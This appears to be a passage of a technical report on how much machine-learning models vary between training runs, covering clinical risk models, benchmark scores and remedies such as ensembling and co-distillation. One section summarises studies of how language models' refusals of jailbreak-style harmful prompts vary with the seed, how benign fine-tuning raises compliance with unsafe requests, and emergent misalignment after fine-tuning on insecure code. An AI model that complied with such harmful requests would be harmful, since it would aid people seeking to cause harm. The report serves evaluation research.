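When a patient's true risk equals the threshold $\tau$, the expected gain from treatment is zero, so treating and not treating are equally good choices. With a threshold of 7%, failing to treat a patient whose true risk is 8% loses a thirteenth as much expected benefit as failing to treat one whose true risk is 20%. In Miller and Blume's simulation, almost all the decisions that changed with the seed were ones where the wrong choice loses little expected benefit.

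This defence works only if the patients whose decisions change are borderline. In the intensive-care study, some patients' scores differed by 57.5 points between networks. Whatever such a patient's true risk was, at least one network must have been wrong by more than 28 points, and a decision based on that score could be a serious mistake. Nobody knows real patients' true risks, so a hospital cannot assume that the patients whose decisions change are borderline.

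Equal average performance can also hide differences between groups of patients. The networks of Dusenberry and colleagues performed equally on average but favoured men or women depending on the seed. Small test sets can also make very different models look equal. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared the confidence intervals of 1,000 models, all but two were indistinguishable from the best model of their type. These included ultrasound models whose accuracies differed by up to 16 points, because the test set had only 156 pictures. A stricter test counts the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Under this test, only 12% of the other runs of one network trained on abdominal scans were indistinguishable from the best run on the test set. However, this comparison is biased towards finding differences, because the best of 50 runs is partly lucky, and the team found that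 validation scores predicted test scores poorly. The runs may well be nearly equal in many cases, but a hospital with a small test set has little evidence of it.

The other defence is that doctors are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues, who also make the argument from justice, cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues on 30% of abdominal and pelvic CT scans, and with their own earlier readings on 25%. If a model varied less than that, using it in place of human readings would make care more consistent, even if its seed was arbitrary. But these disagreement rates cannot be compared directly with the variation in chest X-ray scores, because Zech and colleagues did not convert the scores into diagnoses.

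The strongest reply is that variation between training runs is harder to see than disagreement between radiologists. When two radiologists disagree, a colleague can ask each of them why, and a patient can seek a second opinion. A finished model gives the same answer every time, so running it again doesn't reveal that a model from another training run would have answered differently. The quirks of a single training run also affect every patient the model scores for as long as the hospital uses it, whereas a radiologist's lapse affects one reading.

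Differences between models can also be useful. If every hospital used the same trained model, a patient it wrongly classified as low-risk would get the same answer everywhere. If hospitals trained their models separately, another hospital's model might classify the patient correctly. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can help this way in some settings, but consider them a serious risk in medicine.

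Lopez-Martinez and colleagues set no general limit on acceptable instability. They suggest that the acceptable level depends on how many patients a hospital can help, which groups are affected and how often the hospital retrains the model. Retraining may matter most in practice. If the hospital retrains the care manager's model every month, a patient can drop off the list between March and April even though their health hasn't changed, and someone no sicker can take their place.

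## How language models differ between runs

Developers usually pretrain a chatbot on a large collection of text. In a second stage, called post-training, they fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Repeating post-training with a new seed barely changes which prompts the model refuses, but repeating pretraining with a new seed changes many of its refusals.

### Which prompts a model refuses

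Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on 150 language models with one billion weights each in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models that another team had pretrained on 25 datasets, three times per dataset. The pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the data order. Chang and colleagues then post-trained each of the 75 models twice, changing only the order of the examples.

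Every model gave 20 answers to each of the same 3,212 prompts, which are harmful requests worded in a way that makes refusal less likely. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers labelled as refusals. The correlation between two models' refusal rates across all prompts shows whether they refuse the same ones. Because 20 answers leave some evaluation noise in each rate, Chang and colleagues applied Spearman's correction to the correlation.

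The last column of the table covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. It gives the share of those prompts that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal rates | Rarely refused prompts in common |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run (new post-training seed) | 0.984 | 75% |
| Only the dataset (new pretraining seed) | 0.811 | 61% |
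| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 datasets. The gap between new post-training and new pretraining seeds was also present without Spearman's correction. For the dataset that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, the uncorrected correlations were 0.930 for a new post-training seed and 0.767 for a new pretraining seed.

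Models from different pretraining runs still had much in common. On the 10% of prompts that one model refused least often, a model from another run on the same dataset failed to refuse only about 7% less often. But the differences were consistent enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained copy from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar model among the other copies. The match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They also correctly identified the dataset of a held-out pretraining run in 24 of 50 cases, compared with the two expected by chance.

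### Pretraining again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, on their own hardware. Each rerun took about four days on eight GPUs. The starting weights matched the original's to the last bit, but GPU arithmetic varied between runs. In short test runs, nearly all blocks of weights differed after the first step. After the full 69,369 training steps, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as two runs with different seeds were from each other.

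The refusal rates diverged almost as much. The same-seed reruns correlated with the original at 0.839 and 0.842, and with each other at 0.851, averaging 0.844. On the same dataset, a new pretraining seed gave 0.814 and a new post-training seed gave 0.985, so sharing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. Sharing the seed did not help on harmless prompts, which a cautious model may refuse by mistake. The same-seed average there was 0.819, against 0.851 for runs with different seeds.

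Two further runs combined the initial weights of one released model with the data order of another. Pairs of models correlated at 0.822 if they shared only the initial weights, 0.822 if they shared only the data order, and 0.823 if they shared neither. This is expected if training fully amplifies any small difference, as Summers and Dinneen found with image classifiers. Two post-trained copies of one model agree because they start from the same pretrained weights, which reusing the seed does not recreate.

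### The overall refusal rate moves too

The average also changed, unlike in most of the experiments described so far. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse across all the prompts, and attributed 49% of the variance between models to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are rough, and the dataset's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

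One model estimates the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The dataset averages vary by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, comparing two datasets using one model each should give the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Chang and colleagues measured 23.4%. They treated the average of all six models per dataset as the right answer. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because those six include the models being compared.

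With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. Based on the variance shares, post-training the same pretrained model a second time would lower it only to about 3.1 points. A second post-training run averages out only the smallest of the three parts of the variance.

Two models can refuse at different overall rates even if their refusal rates on individual prompts are highly correlated, because a shift that affects all prompts alike doesn't change the correlation. In a side experiment with OLMo 2, another language model with a billion weights, Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the last post-training step. The refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.981 or more, but the overall refusal rate differed among three seeds by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the test collection. The largest difference was on a collection of harmless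 prompts, where the three models refused 37.3%, 30.9% and 29.7%.

### How far these results reach

The automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit of its labels lowered to 27.8%. The 3.44-point figure is on the judge's scale, so it would change with a better judge.

The judge's mistakes could also have inflated the agreement between copies of one pretrained model, because the copies give similar answers, which the judge may misread in the same way. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand without knowing which model wrote each one. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a pretraining run than for models with different pretraining seeds, with a margin of error from 0.036 to 0.294. With the judge's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203.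 The hand labels therefore support the direction of the result but not its exact size.

All the models also had the same kind of post-training. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public sources, the gap hardly changed (0.178 against 0.175). They did not test a different post-training method, which could well change refusals more than a new seed does.

The models were small by current standards. The gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for one billion. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. Larger experiments of this kind take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten models with seven billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

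Pretraining may matter more than later training for only some kinds of prediction. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, in which a new pretraining seed for the language model BERT added less disagreement on ordinary language tasks than a new fine-tuning seed. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT adds a final layer with random initial weights, while the post-training of Chang and colleagues adds no new weights.

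### Ordinary tasks after repeated pretraining

Repeated pretraining also changes answers to ordinary questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training text was cut into sequences and grouped into batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across the ten runs of each size. The only exceptions were two runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss.

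The researchers measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Runs of the same size ended training with a $\kappa$ of about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each about equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two runs would give different answers to 37.5% of questions, although their accuracies are close.

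*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from five of the ten runs per size gave to each next word. Agreement between the models peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000 and had fallen to 0.5 by step 10,000.

Up to about step 256, the models learned how common each word is and largely ignored context, which made them very similar. Over roughly the next 2,000 steps, they began to use context in different ways and became less alike, even though they all kept getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. The models agreed most on common words. Their predictions of rare words ended up less alike than before training, when every model gave all words about the same probability.

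For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained the ten models that Chang and colleagues cite, each with seven billion weights. The models saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The paper reports that the standard deviation of a test score between seeds is generally well below the test's 95% confidence interval, which reflects the limited number of questions.

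That comparison is not like for like, because a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. The next table therefore divides their intervals by 1.96. The scores come from the last of 21 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. All other figures are averages over all 21.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the number of questions |
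|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU (exam questions, many subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed hard tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |

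On the first three tests, the seed matters much less than the choice of questions. It matters more than the choice of questions on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and a set of competition mathematics problems, so, as with the Greek-language model, errors on different questions in those tests cannot have been independent. Ten runs are too few to tell which matters more on TriviaQA.

The MMLU score is no better than guessing between four options. A model that guesses may favour one letter on every question, and a new seed may change which letter it favours, shifting many answers together. When Madaan and colleagues scored the models by the probability they gave to the full text of each answer instead of its letter, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.22.

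Madaan and colleagues do not report how often the ten models disagreed on individual questions, but the formula linking accuracy and disagreement gives an estimate. If errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.21 points in HellaSwag accuracy means that one of two runs is right and the other wrong on about 9% of questions.

Among the tests Madaan and colleagues used, HellaSwag had the score that varied least. But *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the 410-million-weight PolyPythias runs question by question and found that the questions in HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were clearly noisier than those in the other tests it examined. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models differ in size.

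### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so more researchers have repeated it, although many report only the average scores. Zhou and colleagues also report how much the runs disagree. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. The table shows four of the tasks, with disagreement averaged over the ten pairs of runs.

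| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this text answer the question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| MultiRC (is this answer to a question correct?) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% |

Runs disagreed by similar amounts on WiC and MultiRC, but their accuracy varied four times as much on MultiRC. One failed run would explain this. For example, four runs at 85% and one at 55% average 79%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. In that case, most of the disagreement on MultiRC would come from pairs that include the failed run, while on WiC it would come from ordinary differences between working models.

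Zhou and colleagues report that two runs were both correct on only 52.3% of items in a sentence-matching task with an average accuracy of 90.3%. This result, which they emphasise, cannot be right, because two runs that accurate must both be correct on at least about 81% of items.

Failed runs also occur in newer models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies how wrong labels affect training. It reports three runs of the language model Llama-2, each with a different random seed and 40% of the training labels flipped. One run lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and the third collapsed.

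Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a less drastic failure in their Greek-language model, which scored 7.7 points lower with one of three seeds. In that run, the model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Its score also fell from about 55 to 36 on a logic test that asks whether a statement is true, false or undecidable from the facts given. In one comparison between seeds, the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly dropped from 84.7% to 17.3% because it labelled them undecidable instead. Its answers on the other two classes did not change.

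A single shift in the model's behaviour changed many answers in the same direction, so the changes could not cancel out. Other behaviour was stable, and the model reasoned in Greek in all three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest difference between training methods, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40.

As in pretraining, fixing the seed may not reduce variation between fine-tuning runs. *AQLoRA* (2026) compares two methods of fine-tuning models stored in a low-precision number format. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. In *LODESTAR*, rerunning with the same seed changed the score much less than using a new seed did, but that result came from a single rerun.

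*AQLoRA* also shows that three runs can be too few to measure variability reliably. With three seeds per method, the new method's scores had 71 times the variance of the older method's, a statistically significant difference by the usual test. The ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds per method and 1.2 with six.

### Safety scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatable this effect is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

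Fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above that of the original model in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the same fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Part of that gap may be evaluation noise, since repeated tests of one model also gave varying scores when it sampled its answers. The researchers report overall scores but not how many individual requests changed from refusal to compliance.

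A smaller finding was that the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average with sampled answers than with greedy decoding. The ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that a team with one model per setting could also have found the opposite, depending on the seeds it chose.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and compared the versions trained on insecure code with those trained on secure code. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three others showed one with only one seed.

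For all three of those models, the version trained on insecure code scored worse with both seeds. The differences for Llama-3.1-70B were 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale. Only the larger difference passed the significance test. The seed changed the size of the effect, but classifying each run as significant or not made that change look bigger than it was.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tunes models on generated documents to give them particular beliefs, with one run per setting. To check whether one run was enough, the researchers repeated one setting five times, each time with a new seed and a different sample of documents. They judged that a single run gives a reasonable estimate for settings of that kind, but note that they checked only one setting, one model and an earlier version of the training method.

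### What a test of one checkpoint covers

Most evaluations test a single checkpoint. Run-to-run variance does not matter when the aim is to find out how one released model behaves, because everyone who uses that model gets the weights that were tested. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers and the judge.

The results carry over less well to the developer's next model. If the developer repeats only the post-training, the new model will probably refuse nearly the same prompts, but its overall refusal rate may be several points higher or lower. After a new pretraining run, the results for individual prompts are a much weaker guide, even if the data and the seed are the same. In the models of Chang and colleagues, only about six in ten of the prompts that one run almost never refused were also almost never refused by another run on the same data.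 A list of the old model's weak points would therefore include some that the new model doesn't have and miss new ones.

Single checkpoints are least reliable for comparing methods or datasets. If an estimate of a dataset's refusal behaviour based on one model has a standard error of 3.44 points, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The datasets would have to differ by nearly 10 points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from run-to-run variance. With three pretraining runs per dataset, about 5.5 points would be enough.

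More prompts would not solve this. A test with a million prompts could measure one model's refusal rate almost exactly and still rank two datasets in the wrong order.

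## How to reduce change between runs

Deterministic settings only reproduce one of the possible models, so a hospital that wants its networks' predictions to depend less on the seed has to change how it trains or uses them. The simplest way is to train several networks and average their scores.

### Averaging several models

Suppose one patient's score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs. Runs with different seeds are independent, so the variance of the sum of $N$ scores is $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/N$. The average therefore has a standard deviation of

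$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Four models halve the spread, and ten reduce it to 32% of its original size. Halving it again after ten takes another thirty.

Zech and colleagues divided their 50 chest X-ray models into five groups of ten and averaged the scores within each group. The average coefficient of variation fell from 0.543 for single models to 0.169 for the group averages, close to the 0.172 predicted by dividing by the square root of ten. For pneumothorax it fell from 0.723 to 0.227 (predicted 0.229), and for infiltration from 0.299 to 0.091 (predicted 0.095). This close fit is expected because averaging any independent numbers reduces their variation in the same way. For a patient whose scores average 10%, single models would typically give between 5% and 15%, and ten-model averages between 8% and 12%.

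The number of changed answers falls at about the same rate. Only patients near the decision threshold get different answers, and the width of that zone is proportional to $\sigma$. If $f$ is the density of patients around the threshold, adding up the chance of disagreement across the zone gives

$$D \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\, f\,\sigma$$

so dividing $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{N}$ should divide the disagreement by $\sqrt{N}$ too. Summers and Dinneen measured this on CIFAR-10 by comparing separately trained ensembles of the same size.

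| Models averaged | Disagreement between two ensembles | Predicted by $10.7\%/\sqrt{N}$ | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | | 0.26 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 7.6% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.11 |

Disagreement fell slightly faster than the formula predicts. The last row is the least certain because 100 trained networks make only five ensembles of 20.

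Averaging two networks raises accuracy by about 1.8 points, but the gain from adding more networks shrinks quickly. Averaging two such pairs added another 0.89 points, and going from 20 networks to 40 would add only 0.08.

An ensemble requires training $N$ networks and running all of them for every prediction. This is practical for a hospital with a few hundred X-rays a day but can be a serious problem elsewhere. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) describes Google systems that predict which ads or content people will click on. Most of the weights in these systems are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent categories such as a particular search term. If the total size is fixed, each member of an ensemble gets shorter lists, and the ensemble is less accurate than one large network. Training is also slower because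 the program has to fetch several copies of each list.

Averaging cannot remove mistakes that every run makes. If all the networks treat surgical ink as a sign of cancer, their average will too.

### Averaging without extra training

A snapshot ensemble combines networks saved during a single training run. Summers and Dinneen split 500 epochs into five cycles of 100 and saved the weights in each cycle when the learning rate reached zero. They then raised the learning rate to move the network away from those weights, so that the next snapshot would differ. Averaging the five snapshots lowered disagreement between runs from 10.7% to 6.1%, a result between those for two and three separately trained networks. Five separately trained networks did better, at 4.1%, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that snapshots from one run make similar predictions.

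Test-time augmentation averages one network's predictions over altered copies of a picture. Averaging the predictions for each picture and its mirror image lowered disagreement between runs to 8.2%. Adding small shifts in every direction, for 162 versions of each picture, lowered it to 6.9%, the same as an ensemble of two networks. The averaging reduces differences between runs that depend on the exact position of the pixels, but not those that affect every version of the picture.

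Combining snapshots and augmentation reduced disagreement to 4.6%, as low as with four separately trained networks. This needed no extra training, but it required 810 predictions per picture, one for each combination of five snapshots and 162 augmented versions.

Both methods did less in some other tests:

- On handwritten digits, snapshots left disagreement almost unchanged (0.55% against 0.56%), though augmentation lowered it to 0.38%. Summers and Dinneen suspect that this depends on how closely the network fits its training set.
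- With ResNet-6, their smallest residual network, snapshots lowered disagreement from 20.1% to 14.0%, but accuracy varied as much between runs as before. Anyone who judged the method by accuracy alone would have concluded that it had failed.
- On ImageNet, augmentation lowered disagreement only from 20.7% to 18.2%.
- In a small language model, snapshots lowered disagreement about the next word from 17.4% to 13.7%, but the text predictions were worse on average.

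### Training models to agree

Co-distillation trains two networks side by side, with different starting weights, and penalises them for giving different probabilities to the same case. The developer then keeps one of them. In the version that Bhojanapalli and colleagues developed, the two networks minimise

$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)\Big]$$

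where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to case $i$. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training a network to agree with a partner also makes it agree more with networks from other runs, which had different partners. This is probably because neither network can predict the other's random quirks, so the penalty for disagreeing pulls both towards what most runs have in common. The network that is kept then behaves somewhat like an average of two.

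Bhojanapalli and colleagues combined this with a confidence penalty, which pushes each network's probabilities towards 0 or 1. The penalty is meant to widen the gap between the two most likely classes, so that a small shift between runs is less likely to reverse their order. They also tried training two networks and then a third to imitate their average prediction. The table gives the disagreement between single finished networks from independent runs.

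| Pictures | Ordinary training | Confidence penalty only | Imitating a two-network average | Co-distillation | Co-distillation and confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 26.6% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet | 15.2% | 14.9% | 12.9% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Plant and animal species | 27.0% | 25.8% | 25.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
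| House numbers | 14.3% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| Training cost | 1× | 1× | 3× | 2× | 2× |

Co-distillation reduced disagreement by a fifth to two fifths and also raised accuracy, by 0.7 points on ImageNet. At its best, it came close to the result of averaging two networks, but only one network has to be run after training. The confidence penalty had little effect on its own. For each method, the table shows the setting with the lowest disagreement, which exaggerates small gains such as the drop from 15.2% to 14.9%.

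The confidence penalty also harms calibration. On ImageNet, it raised the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 points. Co-distillation lowered the gap to 2.4. An older form of co-distillation with a different penalty reduced disagreement almost as much, but raised the gap to 12.0. A hospital that uses risk estimates would have to check calibration before adopting either.

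Most of the increase in agreement between runs on ImageNet came from pictures that the networks got wrong. When one run misclassified a picture, another run gave the same wrong answer 55% of the time after ordinary training and 68% of the time after co-distillation.

### Staying close to the previous model

A hospital that retrains every month may care less about whether two new models agree than about whether the new model agrees with last month's. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, train the new model on a mixture of the correct answers and the old model's scores:

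$$\text{target} = \lambda \times \text{correct answer} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{old score}$$

For a patient with pneumonia whom the old model scored 0.7, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 makes the new model train towards 0.85 instead of 1. A smaller $\lambda$ keeps the new model closer to the old one. For the usual losses, the most accurate model within a fixed distance of the old one is provably a mixture of the true probabilities and the old scores. Training on mixed targets leads to the same mixture without solving a much harder optimisation problem.

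In their main experiments, they trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more, and repeated this 100 times. For each method, they chose the setting that changed the fewest predictions while being at least as accurate as training from scratch. With a small network on CIFAR-10, training from scratch changed 52.0% of the old model's predictions. Starting from the old weights (a warm start) changed 47.6%, co-distillation changed 44.6%, and training on mixed targets changed 29.1%. The rates are so high partly because 1,000 images is a very small training set. When the old model had 10,000 images, training on mixed targets still did best with all five network sizes they tried on CIFAR-10.

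Researchers disagree about how closely a new model should imitate the old one on examples the old one got wrong. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes a method called focal loss, which imitates the old model more strongly on examples it got right. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues found that dropping the old model's scores on the examples it misclassified made the results steadily worse. They point out that an old model that gave the right answer a score of 0.49 was nearly right, and that this score carries information the label lacks.

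This method would help the patient who drops off the care manager's list between March and April without any change in health, because it carries forward the chance effects of the first model's training. But if the first model ranked a patient too low, later versions will tend to repeat the error, and a second hospital that started from another seed will still get different predictions. Shamir and Lin warn that warm starts have the same problem, and suggest imitating an ensemble instead. That takes more compute, and *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* notes that methods which train ensembles of both the old and the new model can't help once the old model is in use.

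### Smoother activation functions

For years, the most common activation function in neural networks was ReLU, which turns a unit's negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is 0.001 in one run and -0.001 in another, its weights receive a full update in the first run and none in the second. Many such jumps create more separate valleys in the loss surface, and tiny differences early in training can determine which valley a run enters.

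Shamir and Lin replace the corner with a curve of half-width $b$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -b \\ \dfrac{(x+b)^2}{4b} & -b < x < b \\ x & x \ge b \end{cases}$$

With $b = 0.5$, the slopes at inputs of 0.001 and -0.001 are 0.501 and 0.499, so the two runs make almost the same update.

One measure of change between runs is the relative difference between two models' predictions. For example, click probabilities of 4% and 5% differ by 22% of their average. In one advertising system, the average difference was 17% for single networks with ReLU, 12% for ensembles of three, and 7.5% for single networks with the smooth function, which were as accurate as the ensembles. In another system, the average difference fell from 20% to 10%. Widening the curve of the smooth function makes the models' predictions more similar, but beyond a certain width accuracy falls because the network becomes nearly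 linear. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) had already reported that smooth functions could lower the difference at equal or better accuracy.

These results probably don't carry over to most of the networks in this report. The advertising models see their data once, in roughly chronological order, and in a controlled comparison the networks also started from identical weights. Shamir and Lin say that the benefit disappears if the starting weights are very different or the shuffling is too aggressive. With a smooth function, the loss surface has fewer valleys, but still many. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) also found that heavier shuffling shrinks the benefit. A hospital that trains from random weights and reshuffles every epoch can expect little benefit. The language model BERT uses a smooth function, but its fine-tuning runs still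 differed widely.

### When the training data change too

Several of these remedies can fail if each retraining also uses different data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to predict properties of molecules and materials. Each run used a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random from the training set, with repeats, and is as large as the original. Two runs differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but gave different predictions for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases, depending on the task.

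They then compared five methods. Weight averaging uses the mean of the weights from the later epochs of one run. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and averages 20 predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample with different seeds, and bagging averages those of five networks trained on different bootstrap samples. Twin-bootstrap, their own method, combines bagging with co-distillation by training two networks on different bootstrap samples, penalising differences between their predictions, and averaging those predictions. The table shows the disagreement between runs for four of the nine tasks, on one of three train/test splits.

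| Predicted property | Training cases | One network | Weight averaging | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble (5) | Bagging (5) | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver damage from a drug | 304 | 16.8% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Blocking of an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | 968 | 16.1% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Heat stability of porous materials | 1,251 | 21.8% | 16.9% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
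| Causing genetic mutations | 4,658 | 15.2% | 15.1% | 17.0% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Deep ensembles, so effective against new seeds, did almost nothing in three of these tasks. The reason is that the five members share one data sample. Let $\sigma_d^2$ be the variance of a score that comes from the sample and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance that comes from the seed. Averaging $K$ networks gives

$$\text{same sample: } \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{different samples: } \frac{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_r^2}{K}$$

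In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 patients, new seeds produced only about 8% as much variance as new data. At that ratio, a five-member deep ensemble would lower the spread of a score by about 3%. The networks here were also small and had few training cases. For the porous materials, where the deep ensemble helped, the same formula implies that about half the variance came from the seed.

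Bagging looks better in this test than it would with new data, however. All the bootstrap samples come from one pool of cases, and five of them together contain over 99% of it. Two bagged ensembles therefore train on almost the same cases, while two deep ensembles each train on a different 63%. Bagging reduces the effect of individual cases on the predictions, so it would probably still have helped if the researchers had collected a new pool of molecules for each run, but by less. Most projects that retrain on the same data don't draw bootstrap samples, and for them an ordinary ensemble is enough.

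One of Prastalo and Jablonka's tests suggests that the agreement penalty accounts for much of twin-bootstrap's success, though they attribute it to training the two networks on different samples. When both networks trained on the same sample with the same penalty, disagreement still fell by 5.3 points on average over 11 tasks, compared with 7.7 for twin-bootstrap. So a strong enough agreement penalty also reduces variation from data, which a plain ensemble does not do.

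That penalty can make a model much less accurate, or even useless, if it is too strong. The strength chosen on the enzyme task lowered accuracy on the porous materials by 7.1 points. On a pretrained image network, it lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 61.8%. For one chemistry task with a pretrained model, disagreement fell by almost 5 points because the model had started giving every molecule the same answer, which made it useless. With a weaker penalty, chosen by checking accuracy on a development dataset, the image network kept nearly all its accuracy (87.2%) and disagreement fell from 11.1% to 5.0%.

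### Simpler models and longer training

Logistic regression gives the same model for every seed if the optimiser runs until it reaches the single lowest point of the loss. Miller and Blume probably saw instability under stochastic gradient descent because training stopped before reaching that point.

Running the optimiser for longer doesn't do the same for a neural network, which has many low points to settle in. Summers and Dinneen trained their CIFAR-10 network for anywhere between 50 and 2,000 epochs, and disagreement stayed between 10.6% and 11.4%. Other optimisers, limits on the size of each update, and random nudges to the weights didn't help either. Earlier researchers had reported that an aggressive form of weight averaging stabilised language models. Summers and Dinneen could only get it to train after modifying it, and then it made no difference. (A longer warm-up and a wider network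 did reduce sensitivity in the experiments described earlier.)

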